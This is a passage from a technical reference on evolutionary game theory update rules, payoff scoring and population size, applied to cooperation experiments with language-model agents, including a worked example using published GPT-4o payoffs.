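Ohtsuki and colleagues model imitation as death-birth updating in which each agent is also its own neighbour. The link from an agent to itself counts twice because both ends attach to that agent, so the threshold rises from *k* to *k* + 2. The threshold is higher because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, which makes them less likely to switch.

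### Which step uses payoff

Whether a network helps cooperators depends on which event uses payoff, as well as on the order of death and birth. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* examines all four combinations for a broad class of networks. If the program first picks an agent to copy at random and then removes one of its neighbours, preferring low earners, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. If it first removes an agent from the whole population, preferring low earners, and then lets a random neighbour fill the place, the network does not help cooperators. The network can help them only if payoff affects the second step, in which neighbours compete with one another.

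Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, show that birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whether the population starts with a lone cooperator or any other arrangement. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find it troubling that so much depends on the choice between birth-death and death-birth updating, since natural populations do not strictly alternate births and deaths. They propose a rule that mixes the two.

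Pairwise comparison has the same problem. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* points out that an agent considers all its neighbours under the death-birth and imitation rules but only one under pairwise comparison. The two competitors are then adjacent again, and a defector's payoff is higher than a neighbouring cooperator's by *ck* on average. Using the Fermi rule on a network therefore does not favour cooperation at *b*/*c* > *k* when selection is weak.

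### Small populations and other payoffs

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked their thresholds in simulations of 100 and 500 agents, with a million runs per condition. The death-birth threshold also held approximately on irregular networks when *k* was the average number of neighbours. It held less closely on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. A ratio above *k* was necessary but not always sufficient, especially in the smaller population.

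This matters for experiments with language models, which often use few agents. With *N* agents on a regular network, the exact death-birth threshold under weak selection is

*k*(*N* − 2) / (*N* − 2*k*).

When each agent has four neighbours (*k* = 4), the minimum ratio is about 4.3 with 100 agents but 10 with 12 agents. If each agent has at least half as many neighbours as the population has agents, no ratio is high enough.

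The standard Prisoner's Dilemma also does not fit a single benefit and cost, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Ohtsuki and colleagues give a more general condition for such games. With the usual payoffs, death-birth updating favours a lone cooperator only if

3(*k* + 1)² > 7*k*² − 4*k* + 4.

This holds on a ring but fails for any larger *k*. Experimenters who use these payoffs on a network where each agent has four or more neighbours should not expect clustering alone to favour unconditional cooperators under weak selection. Strategies that respond to others' behaviour, such as Tit-for-Tat, can still succeed for other reasons.

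### Updating all agents at once or one at a time

Experimenters must also decide whether all agents update at the same time. The classic dispute about this choice began with a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, which *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* calls pioneering. They placed unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid, and all agents updated at once, each imitating the best scorer nearby. Cooperators survived in clusters alongside the defectors, although the agents had no memory.

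Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, objected that a computer program can behave differently from the system it simulates. Real individuals do not all act at the same time. When Huberman and Glance updated the agents one at a time, defectors took over the grid at payoffs where cooperators had survived under simultaneous updating.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperators could also persist over a range of payoffs when agents updated individually. This supported the general claim that space can sustain cooperation, but it did not show that the timing of updates is unimportant.

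On the ring, timing alone can change the result. Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and agents copy the best scorer, as on Nowak and May's grid. A lone defector among cooperators earns 6 points, its neighbours earn 1 each, and the cooperators beyond them earn 4. If everyone updates at once, both neighbours copy the defector. The two outer defectors then earn 3 each, but the cooperators next to them each have a cooperating neighbour with 4 points, so the spread stops at three defectors. If agents update one at a time, the first neighbour to update becomes a defector, which lowers the original defector's score to 3. The other neighbour then copies the cooperator with 4 points, and the spread stops at two defectors.

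One-by-one updating helps cooperators in this example but hurt them in Huberman and Glance's simulations. Later work has found other cases where it helps. One is a version of the Hawk–Dove game in which agents cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. According to EvoLudo's tutorial on evolutionary simulations, *Cooperation in structured populations*, spatial structure promotes cooperation in this game only if agents update at different times, and inhibits it if they update together.

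The choice between simultaneous and individual updates should depend on the process that the experiment represents. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* interprets simultaneous updates as non-overlapping generations and individual updates as overlapping ones. A firm that replaces all its agents on the same day resembles the first case, while users who switch assistants at different times resemble the second. If neither timing is clearly right, experimenters should run both.

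### Whom an agent compares itself with

An aggressive agent can earn more than the opponent it exploits and still earn less than the population average. In a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against its cooperative strategies, which earned 1.55. But in a population of four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, the aggressive agents average about 2.08 points, compared with 2.47 for the cooperative agents and 2.34 for the whole population, because cooperative and neutral agents score highly when they play one another.

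Which scores an agent compares can change which strategy is more likely to spread. Suppose a cooperative agent uses the Fermi rule with β = 1 to decide whether to copy an aggressive agent. It copies with probability 0.63 if it compares their scores from the match between them, but with probability 0.40 if it compares their average scores across all matches. Comparing scores from a single match favours the strategy that beats its opponent, even if that strategy lowers everyone's scores.

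Networks create a similar problem because neighbours are often also opponents. On the ring, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster scores 1 point, its defecting neighbour scores 3, and its cooperating neighbour scores 4. The edge cooperator misses the highest score if it looks only at the defector.

If agents played only with their neighbours but could copy anyone, copies of a cooperator would appear all over the network, often among defectors. Clusters of cooperators would then break up, and cooperators would no longer have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. An experimenter therefore has to report both who plays with whom and who copies whom.

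### Experiments with language models

The thresholds describe agents that inherit or copy fixed strategies, so they may not apply to language models that choose each move themselves. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024), GPT-4 cooperated at high levels on sparse networks, particularly when *b*/*c* exceeded *k*, but GPT-3.5's cooperation hardly changed with the network or the ratio. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reuses networks from an experiment with human players. Theory had predicted more cooperation on the networks with hubs, but the players' cooperation settled at similar levels on every network.

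Other experiments do let language-model agents copy or learn from peers. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* and *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà) place the agents on networks. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents can learn from anyone in the population.

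| Study | Network | Population | Rule | Runs | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Several, including scale-free, complete and star | 50 GPT-4o agents | Copying and mutation of prompts | Abstract gives no number | Network and language |
| de Curtò and de Zarzà | Small-world, scale-free and random | 40 agents, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B | Fermi learning from neighbours, mixed with own payoff and model advice | One per network, ten per rule in the main comparison | Network and update rule |
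| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | None, but two playing groups of four | 8 agents on Llama 3 70B | Fermi copying from any agent, β = 1 | One per condition, six in total | Starting mixture and punishment costs |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | None | 10 agents in the rule-based version | Learning from peers' reported results | Ten per condition | Models, starting beliefs, resource growth and access to peers' results |

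Only de Curtò and de Zarzà compared update rules. The common-pool study removed social learning in some conditions but did not compare ways of copying.

#### The multilingual Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, strategies are prompts written in English, French or Hindi. The program copies and mutates these prompts for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, and was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated most on complete networks, where all agents are connected to each other, and on stars, where every other agent is connected only to a central hub. Replacing the hub changes every other agent's only opponent, so large swings on stars are unsurprising.

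More cooperative agents tended to have higher fitness on most networks, but not on complete networks or stars. If clustering explains this tendency, we would expect it to be absent on a complete network, where everyone has the same neighbours. But the networks also differ in how many links they have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their shape.

Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and French ones fluctuated more than the others. These differences need not come from selection, because language could affect how agents play or how mutation changes their prompts.

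#### Network societies with two update rules

De Curtò and de Zarzà give every agent a probability of cooperating and have it play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours for 50 steps. After each step, the agent moves its probability towards a mixture of three targets. The first, weighted 40%, is based on its neighbours' average strategy and counts for more if they earned more than the agent. The second, weighted 35%, depends on the agent's own payoff, and the third, weighted 25%, depends on advice from the language model. In a comparison condition, the model's advice alone determines the change. At step 30, the researchers turn 15% of the agents into defectors to see whether cooperation recovers.

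The table shows averages over ten runs with each rule on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long-range.

| | Mixed rule | Model advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Final cooperation | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| Highest cooperation | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| Standard deviation over time | 6.1 points | 0.6 points |

The difference in final cooperation is not statistically significant, but cooperation rises and falls much more under the mixed rule. De Curtò and de Zarzà take this responsiveness as evidence that an evolutionary rule is essential for coordination. Their results support a claim about how cooperation changes over time, but not about its final level.

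The second target also pushes successful defectors towards cooperation, because it depends on how much an agent earns per neighbour, regardless of which move earned it. An agent that defects against cooperators earns 5 points per neighbour, which sets its target at a 92% probability of cooperating. An ordinary evolutionary rule would instead make that agent's strategy spread. When two agents defect against each other, each earns 1 point and the target is 31%.

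This push and the model's consistent recommendations to cooperate probably contributed more to the high cooperation than clustering did. With these payoffs, death-birth updating would not favour unconditional cooperators on a regular network where each agent has six neighbours, the average in the small-world network. De Curtò and de Zarzà's rule also responds strongly to payoff differences, so the weak-selection theory is only a rough guide.

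In single runs, cooperation was about 68% on all three networks before the program introduced the extra defectors. It ended at 60% on the small-world network, 55% on the random one and 46% on the scale-free one. The scale-free network therefore had the lowest cooperation here, but it had the highest in the multilingual study. The two experiments use different models and rules, and only this one introduces a shock, so they do not establish which kind of network is best for cooperation.

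#### The Diner's Dilemma

In Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' game, four agents share a restaurant bill, and each can order a budget or a premium meal. Ordering the premium meal counts as defecting, because the others pay part of its price. The agents have one of four strategies:

- Moralists order the budget meal, and punish both defectors and agents who fail to punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish only defectors.
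- Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then cooperate.

Each of the six runs lasted ten rounds. When the prompt left the costs of punishment to the model, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixtures. When being punished cost three or six times as much as punishing, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced or nearly displaced the reluctant cooperators. Moralists took over completely in two of these four runs and coexisted with cooperator-punishers in the other two.

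Punishment plausibly explains why reluctant cooperators declined, but the effect's reliability is unknown because each condition was run only once. The differences between the four runs may be due to drift alone, since moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once everyone cooperates and punishes defectors. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues also attribute the continuing fluctuations to chance and call for more systematic tests.

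Agents played only within their group of four but could copy anyone in the population. In one starting mixture, one group had a single agent that punished defectors and the other had three. Defectors in the first group could therefore receive fewer penalties and become attractive for agents in the second group to copy, even though defecting there would have drawn more penalties.

#### The common-pool study

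*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* has agents harvest a shared, regrowing stock for up to 50 rounds. A run ends early if the stock collapses or an agent starves. In a version without language models, agents meet a random peer and copy its strategy with a probability given by the Fermi formula. Language-model agents instead read about a few peers' actions and results and decide what to change. They may ignore the most successful peer or misunderstand why it did well. The experimenter also has no equivalent of the Fermi formula's β, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.

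Agents can also vote on a shared norm. Populations lasted an average of 16.2 rounds when agents could neither see peers' results nor vote, and 17.6 when they could only see peers' results, compared with a reference average of 21.0. Learning from peers added little by itself. The paper suggests that agents may imitate short-term winners, which is especially risky when overharvesting brings immediate gains but later depletes the stock.

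The paper also reports that voting alone sometimes worked better than voting combined with social learning, particularly when agents started with selfish beliefs. Its figures are not a direct test of this, because they compare selfish populations that could only vote (38.2 rounds) with what the paper labels the average for all voting-only populations (27.1 rounds).

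## What is scored, and how each rule reads the score

A replacement rule acts on one number per agent, and how a program computes that number can affect which agents survive. Two experimenters who use the same game, agents and rule may keep different agents if one adds up payoffs and the other averages them. *Stochastic selection processes* (2015) therefore treats the step from payoff to fitness as a separate part of a model, alongside the game and the update rule.

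### The last round of the Donor Game

Agents in the Donor Game alternate between giving and receiving, so half of them end the game as recipients. Suppose 12 agents start with 10 units each, every donor gives half of what it has, and the program doubles each gift.

| After round | That round's donors hold | That round's recipients hold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
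| 3 | 12.5 | 35 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 211 | 577 | 2.7 |

All 12 agents behave identically, but the last-round recipients finish with about 2.7 times as much as the last-round donors. A longer game would not close this gap, because if the ratio is *r* after one round, it is 2 + 2/*r* after the next, and it settles at 1 + √3, or about 2.73. Keeping the richer half would therefore keep the six agents who happened to receive last.

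A last-round donor could survive only by giving less. If one such donor gave nothing in round 12, it would keep 422 units and its recipient would finish with 155, so the donor would survive instead of the recipient.

This is why Vallinder and Hughes run each generation's game twice. The program resets all resources and donation records between the two games, makes each agent a recipient in the last round of one game, and ranks the agents by their average final resources. In the example, every agent then scores 394.

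The correction removes the advantage of receiving last, but an agent's score still depends heavily on one partner. A last-round recipient holds 577 units, and 422 of them come from the final gift. That gift is more than half of what the agent earns in the two games together. If the partner gives 40% instead of 50%, the agent's average falls by 42 units. If the agent gives 40% instead of 50% as the last-round donor, its average rises by only 21. Averaging the logarithms of the two final holdings would make these effects nearly equal in size, because logarithms measure each change relative to the holding it changes.

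### Luck and the number of games

Luck weakens selection more under some rules than others. Suppose one agent's strategy earns 1 point more than another's on average. Under the Fermi rule with β = 4, the lower-scoring agent copies the better strategy with probability 0.98 if the lead is always 1 point. If luck produces a lead of 6 points half the time and a deficit of 4 points the other half, the average lead is still 1, but the probability of copying falls to 0.50. At β = 0.1, the probability is 0.52 in both cases. Top-fraction selection resembles the Fermi rule with a very high β, so luck affects it strongly too.

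Playing too few games before selection can reverse its direction. According to the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), defectors can spread in the Harmony game, in which cooperating always pays more, if selection acts quickly enough. Suppose a cooperator earns 4 points against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 and 1. An agent always gains a point by switching to cooperation, and in an evenly mixed population cooperators average 3 points and defectors 2. But if the program lets two agents play once and immediately copies the higher scorer over the lower, defectors win every mixed pair by 3 points to 2 and take over.

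In the Stag Hunt, fast selection can have the opposite effect. The review describes one model in which everyone plays everyone, and hunting alone, the safer choice, prevails. In another model, each player plays only one game before selection, and hunting together prevails. Later work found that the second result depends on population size and mutation rate.

Agents may also play unequal numbers of games. In the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), each agent usually picks one partner and may be picked by several others, and its score is the sum of its payoffs. In a large population, about 37% of agents play only one game and 26% play three or more. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 and mutual defection 0, so when nearly everyone cooperates, an agent's score mostly reflects how many others picked it. Nowak reports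 that more games per agent do not change the results. But the main results come from populations of at least 1,000, in which many agents can carry similar strategies and their luck averages out. With the same scoring, chance would matter much more in a population of 12.

### Shifting and scaling payoffs

Experimenters often add a constant to all payoffs to avoid negative numbers, or multiply them to get convenient units. These changes don't affect the game's incentives, but they can change which agents get copied. The table compares two agents that earn 2 and 3 points.

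| | Original scores: 2 and 3 | Multiplied by 10: 20 and 30 | Increased by 10: 12 and 13 | Logarithms: 0.69 and 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-fraction selection: who ranks higher | The second agent | The second agent | The second agent | The second agent |
| Moran process: chance of copying the second agent rather than the first | 60% | 60% | 52% | 61% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1: chance that the first agent copies the second | 73% | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

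Top-fraction selection picks the same agents after any transformation that preserves the order of the final scores. Transforming payoffs before combining them can change that order. For example, an agent that finishes two Donor Games with 1,000 and 100 units has a higher average than one that finishes both with 500, but a lower average logarithm. Removal by threshold is more sensitive, because even adding a constant to every score can change who survives unless the experimenter raises or lowers the threshold by the same amount.

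**The Moran process** depends on the ratio between scores. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, while adding a positive constant brings it closer to 1 and weakens selection. *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2010) notes that negative payoffs limit the selection strength *w* in the usual formula, 1 − *w* + *w*π, because an agent cannot have a negative chance of being copied. If the lowest payoff is −10, *w* has to be below 1/11.

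With this formula, scaling up all payoffs also strengthens selection whenever *w* is between 0 and 1, because the 1 − *w* term does not grow. At *w* = 0.1, payoffs of 2 and 3 give the agent with the higher payoff a 52% chance of being the one copied, and payoffs of 20 and 30 give it a 57% chance.

**The Fermi rule** depends on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect, and multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength β by 10. Experimenters can do this without noticing if they switch from an agent's average payoff per round to its total over ten rounds. Taking logarithms of the scores makes the rule respond to ratios instead, which may suit the Donor Game because its scores can range from a few units to tens of thousands.

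### When the agents see the scaled payoffs

Rescaling scores inside the program affects only the replacement rule, but rescaling the payoffs in the prompt can also change how language models play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in 10,000 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. In each game, a model played ten rounds against itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the experimenters multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language and told each player it was either cooperative or selfish.

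The baseline for comparison is a calculation of how a population of 100 agents would evolve with four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. It uses the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, rare mutation, and a 5% chance of error in each move. Payoffs affect the calculation only through the product of β and the scaling factor, so larger payoffs mean stronger selection.

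The table shows how common constant defection is in the baseline and how many of the models' ten-round records are closer to it than to any of the other three strategies.

| Constant defection | Payoffs × 0.01 | Payoffs × 1 | Payoffs × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary baseline* | *27%* | *61%* | *100%* |
| All five models | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 46% | 28% | 18% |
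| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67% | 11% | 9% |

Defection rises with payoff scale in the baseline but falls in the models' combined results. In the baseline, constant defection was more common at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of population size, β and error rate that Han and colleagues tried. The fall among the models comes mainly from GPT and Grok, while the other three defect slightly more at the largest scale than at the smallest.

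Han and colleagues present the comparison only as a descriptive contrast. It does not test whether evolutionary theory applies to language models, because the experiment had no generations and did not remove or copy agents. The researchers also warn that the labels indicate which strategy a record resembles, since many records match none of the four exactly.

The experiment provides good evidence that the size of the payoff numbers affects play. Grok's overall cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten scales, and Claude's from 37% to 45%. Grok's rate on the opening move varied by 76 percentage points, which means much of the effect was present before the players had any history to respond to. Gemini and Qwen cooperated less at the largest scale than at the smallest, so larger payoffs did not simply make the models more cooperative.

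The effect of scale also varied with language. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, while in Chinese it rose from 39% to 66%. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward, so language alone may not explain such differences.

The scale also changed the effect of the instructions. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini did the reverse at larger scales, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. One possible reason is that, in an interrogation, "cooperative" can mean helping the police. In a generational experiment where newcomers inherit an attitude label, changing the units could therefore reverse the label's effect.

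Experimenters who want to vary selection strength should therefore change β or rescale the scores after play, and leave the numbers in the prompt unchanged. Top-fraction selection has the same problem. Although it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, agents may earn different scores if they see different numbers.

### Total or average payoff on networks

When agents on a network have unequal numbers of neighbours, the experimenter has to choose whether to score them by total payoff or by average payoff per neighbour. For example, with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a defector with ten defecting neighbours earns 10 × 1 = 10 points, while a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 × 3 = 6. The defector has the higher total even though the cooperator averages 3 points per neighbour and the defector only 1.

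If the program scores agents by total payoff and they receive different numbers of payoffs, adding a constant to every payoff can affect selection under all the rules, including top-fraction selection. Subtracting 1 point from each payoff lowers the defector's total from 10 to 0 and the cooperator's from 6 to 4, which puts the cooperator ahead. It lowers both averages by 1, so their order doesn't change.

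Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, ran simulations of 4,900 agents with about four neighbours each. When agents were scored by total payoff, raising or lowering every payoff in the Hawk–Dove game by 1 clearly changed how much they cooperated. It also changed which networks had the most cooperation. After the downward shift, scale-free networks had less cooperation than a regular grid.

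Totals reflect the advantage of having many contacts, while averages make sense if contacts take effort to maintain or if players with many contacts spend less time on each. Luthi and colleagues propose a third score, which subtracts from each payoff the most a player could guarantee itself, then sums the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amount is the payoff for mutual defection, so the score is the same as in the example after subtracting 1. It preserves the influence of hubs and does not change if the experimenter adds the same amount to every payoff.

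Whether the program scores agents by totals or averages has a large effect on cooperation. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* finds that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on scale-free networks falls steadily as scoring shifts from totals to averages. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) explains why, using a star network with *N* outer agents connected to a hub. An outer agent that cooperates always bears the full cost *c*. It adds the full benefit *b* to the hub's score if the program uses totals, but only *b*/*N* if it uses averages.

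Whether adding links helps or hurts cooperation may also depend on the score. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), which starts with few cooperators, a higher average number of neighbours reduces cooperation when agents are scored by total payoff and increases it when they are scored by average payoff.

Total payoffs also complicate comparisons between networks when the experimenter uses the Fermi rule. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents that deceive, tell the truth or investigate others, without using language models. They scored agents by total payoff and set β to 10 on every network. Agents have four neighbours on the grid but 899 in the fully connected population. An agent that earns an average of 0.01 more per neighbour is therefore copied with probability 0.60 on the grid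 and almost certainly in the fully connected population. Song and colleagues attribute the differences between their networks to structure, but differences in selection strength could contribute, and repeating the simulations with average payoffs would show how much.

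## One population under three rules: a worked example

Top-fraction selection, the Moran process and the Fermi rule can lead the same population to different outcomes. In this example, the population has 12 agents, each either cooperative or aggressive. They earn the average points per round that Willis and colleagues measured in 2025 for GPT-4o's strategies under the default prompt.

| | Against a cooperative agent | Against an aggressive agent |
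|---|---|---|
| A cooperative agent earns | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| An aggressive agent earns | 2.09 | 1.81 |

The payoffs are published, but the calculation is original to this reference. It leaves out neutral agents, noise and mutation. It also assumes that every match pays exactly the average. In the experiment, agents drew a new strategy for each match, so their payoffs could be above or below the average. Every agent plays each of the other 11 once per generation.

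### When cooperators earn more

With *i* cooperators in the population, each of them meets *i* − 1 other cooperators and 12 − *i* aggressors. Each aggressor meets *i* cooperators and 11 − *i* other aggressors. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: [3.00(*i* − 1) + 1.55(12 − *i*)] / 11

aggressor: [2.09*i* + 1.81(11 − *i*)] / 11

With four cooperators, cooperators earn (9.00 + 12.40)/11 = 1.945 and defectors earn (8.36 + 12.67)/11 = 1.912. With three, cooperators earn (6.00 + 13.95)/11 = 1.814 and defectors earn (6.27 + 14.48)/11 = 1.886. With *i* cooperators, the cooperators' lead is (1.17*i* − 4.31)/11, which is positive when *i* is above 3.7, so cooperators earn more when there are at least four of them.

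### Keeping the top half

If the population starts with four cooperators, all four rank above the eight aggressors. The top six are then four cooperators and two aggressors. If each survivor leaves one copy, the next generation has eight cooperators, who average 2.473 points against the aggressors' 2.014. Cooperators then fill all of the top six places, and the generation after that is entirely cooperative.

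If the population starts with three cooperators, the nine aggressors rank higher and fill all six places, so the next generation is entirely aggressive. In this example, a difference of one agent at the start changes the outcome.

The result from four cooperators depends on a lead of 0.034 points per round, less than 2% of what either type earns. GPT-4o's neutral strategies behave almost like its cooperative ones, but aggressors earn 2.26 against the neutral strategies and 2.09 against the cooperative ones. With four neutral agents instead of four cooperative ones, the aggressors lead by 1.974 to 1.943, and the same rule produces an entirely aggressive population.

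Luck would make the outcome less certain. If chance varied each agent's average score with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a given cooperator would outscore a given aggressor 59% of the time with four cooperators and 30% of the time with three.

### The Moran process

Under the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff, four cooperators have only a slight advantage. In the first generation their number rises with probability 22.5% and falls with probability 22.1%.

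The fixation formula given earlier calculates the chance of takeover from such small advantages. It uses γ, the aggressors' payoff divided by the cooperators', for each number of cooperators from 1 to 11. The last column gives the product of all the γ values up to that row.

| Cooperators | Cooperator's average | Aggressor's average | γ | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.550 | 1.835 | 1.184 | 1.18 |
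| 2 | 1.682 | 1.861 | 1.106 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.814 | 1.886 | 1.040 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.945 | 1.912 | 0.983 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.077 | 1.937 | 0.933 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.209 | 1.963 | 0.888 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 2.341 | 1.988 | 0.849 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 2.473 | 2.014 | 0.814 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 2.605 | 2.039 | 0.783 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.736 | 2.065 | 0.754 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 2.868 | 2.090 | 0.729 | 0.33 |

The denominator of the formula is 1 plus the sum of the last column, or 11.64. If the population starts with four cooperators, the numerator is 1 plus the first three products, or 1 + 1.18 + 1.31 + 1.36 = 4.85. The chance of takeover is then 4.85/11.64, or 42%. If it starts with three, the chance is (1 + 1.18 + 1.31)/11.64, or 30%.

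### The Fermi rule

Under the Fermi rule, with one agent updating at a time, γ becomes e^(−β × the cooperators' lead). With four cooperators, γ is 0.967 at β = 1 and 0.714 at β = 10. With three, γ is 1.075 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 10. These values use the average payoffs above without rescaling them.

| Chance that cooperators take over | From 3 of 12 | From 4 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| *Neutral benchmark* | *25%* | *33%* |
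| Moran process | 30% | 42% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 34% | 48% |
| Fermi rule, β = 10 | 23% | 63% |
| Keeping the top half | 0% | 100% |

Three cooperators earn less than the aggressors, yet under the Moran process and the Fermi rule at β = 1 they take over more often than under drift. One chance replacement brings them to four, where they earn more than the aggressors, and their lead then grows with their number to as much as 0.78 points, while their disadvantage is never more than 0.29. At β = 10, the early disadvantage matters more, and they take over less often than under drift. At β = 100, they take over less than 0.1% of the time from three and 97% of the time from four, close to the results of keeping the top half.

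The Moran process selects less strongly here than the Fermi rule at β = 1, because a lead of 0.1 is only a 5% advantage when both types earn about 2 points. The Fermi rule at β = 0.5 gives 31% and 43%, almost the same as the Moran process.

### Comparison with the published runs

If neutral agents are counted as cooperators, the calculation predicts that 58% of runs starting from Willis and colleagues' 8:2:2 mix will end aggressive. The published result, 66% of 100 runs, is within sampling error of both this prediction and the 67% expected under neutral drift.

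Part of the difference probably comes from treating neutral agents as cooperative, since aggressors earn more against them. Averaging the payoffs of the two attitudes gives the 61% calculated earlier.

A single comparison based on 100 runs is a weak test of the method, but the same simplified calculation can be applied to other models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports the payoffs and outcomes for four of them.

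| Default prompt, 8:2:2, no noise | Calculated aggressive outcomes | Published | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 66% | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 36% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 12% | 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 24% | 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 36% | 500 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20% | 22% | 500 |

Only the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly larger than sampling error. The assumption of fixed payoffs may explain this difference. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compared the fixation formula with simulations for pairs of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies. The formula matched the simulations perfectly when both strategies were deterministic, but not when strategies made random choices, because average payoffs then leave out the variation between matches. Payoffs also vary when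 agents draw a new strategy for every match, even if each strategy is deterministic.

### Larger populations

If the payoffs and the starting share of one third stay fixed, adding more agents raises the cooperators' chance of taking over the population under the Moran process. The neutral benchmark stays at 33%.

| Agents | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators earn more from | Chance of takeover |
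|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 42% |
| 24 | 8 | 7 | 52% |
| 60 | 20 | 15 | 68% |
| 120 | 40 | 28 | 80% |

Drift causes most of the difference. In a population of 12, losing one of the four cooperators is enough to make the rest earn less than the other agents. In a population of 120, the cooperators have to lose 13 of their 40 before that happens, which is less likely to occur by chance.

The break-even share also falls, from 31% with 12 agents to 23% with 120. An agent does not play itself, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its opponents than an aggressor does. That difference is one opponent out of 11 in the small population and one out of 119 in the large one. If each of the 12 agents also played a copy of itself, the difference would disappear and the cooperators' chance would rise from 42% to 47%. The rest of the rise, from 47% to 80%, comes from weaker drift.

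Under top-fraction selection, the shift in the break-even share can reverse the result. Starting with 25% cooperators and keeping the top half, a population of 12 agents becomes entirely aggressive in one generation. With 120 agents, the 30 cooperators average 1.903 points and the aggressors 1.881. The cooperators all survive the first cut, then make up half of the next generation and all of the one after.

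The outcome follows the payoffs more closely in larger populations. This does not favour cooperation in general, because cooperators that start below 22% of a large enough population would almost always die out.

Newer models did well in populations of 12 but worsened outcomes in Willis and colleagues' larger 2026 experiment, and Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether population size or the replacement rule explains the difference. With the payoffs used here, a larger population helps cooperators when they start as one third of it, so size alone would not explain the worse outcomes. The 2026 experiment also used different games and larger playing groups.

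### Harming rivals when few compete

Because an agent does not play itself, it can benefit from making others worse off. Suppose that in a population of *N*, one agent gives up *x* points in every match to lower its opponent's payoff by *y*. Its own average falls by *x*. Each of its rivals meets it in only one of *N* − 1 matches, so their averages fall by *y*/(*N* − 1). The agent gains relative to them if

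*y* > (*N* − 1)*x*.

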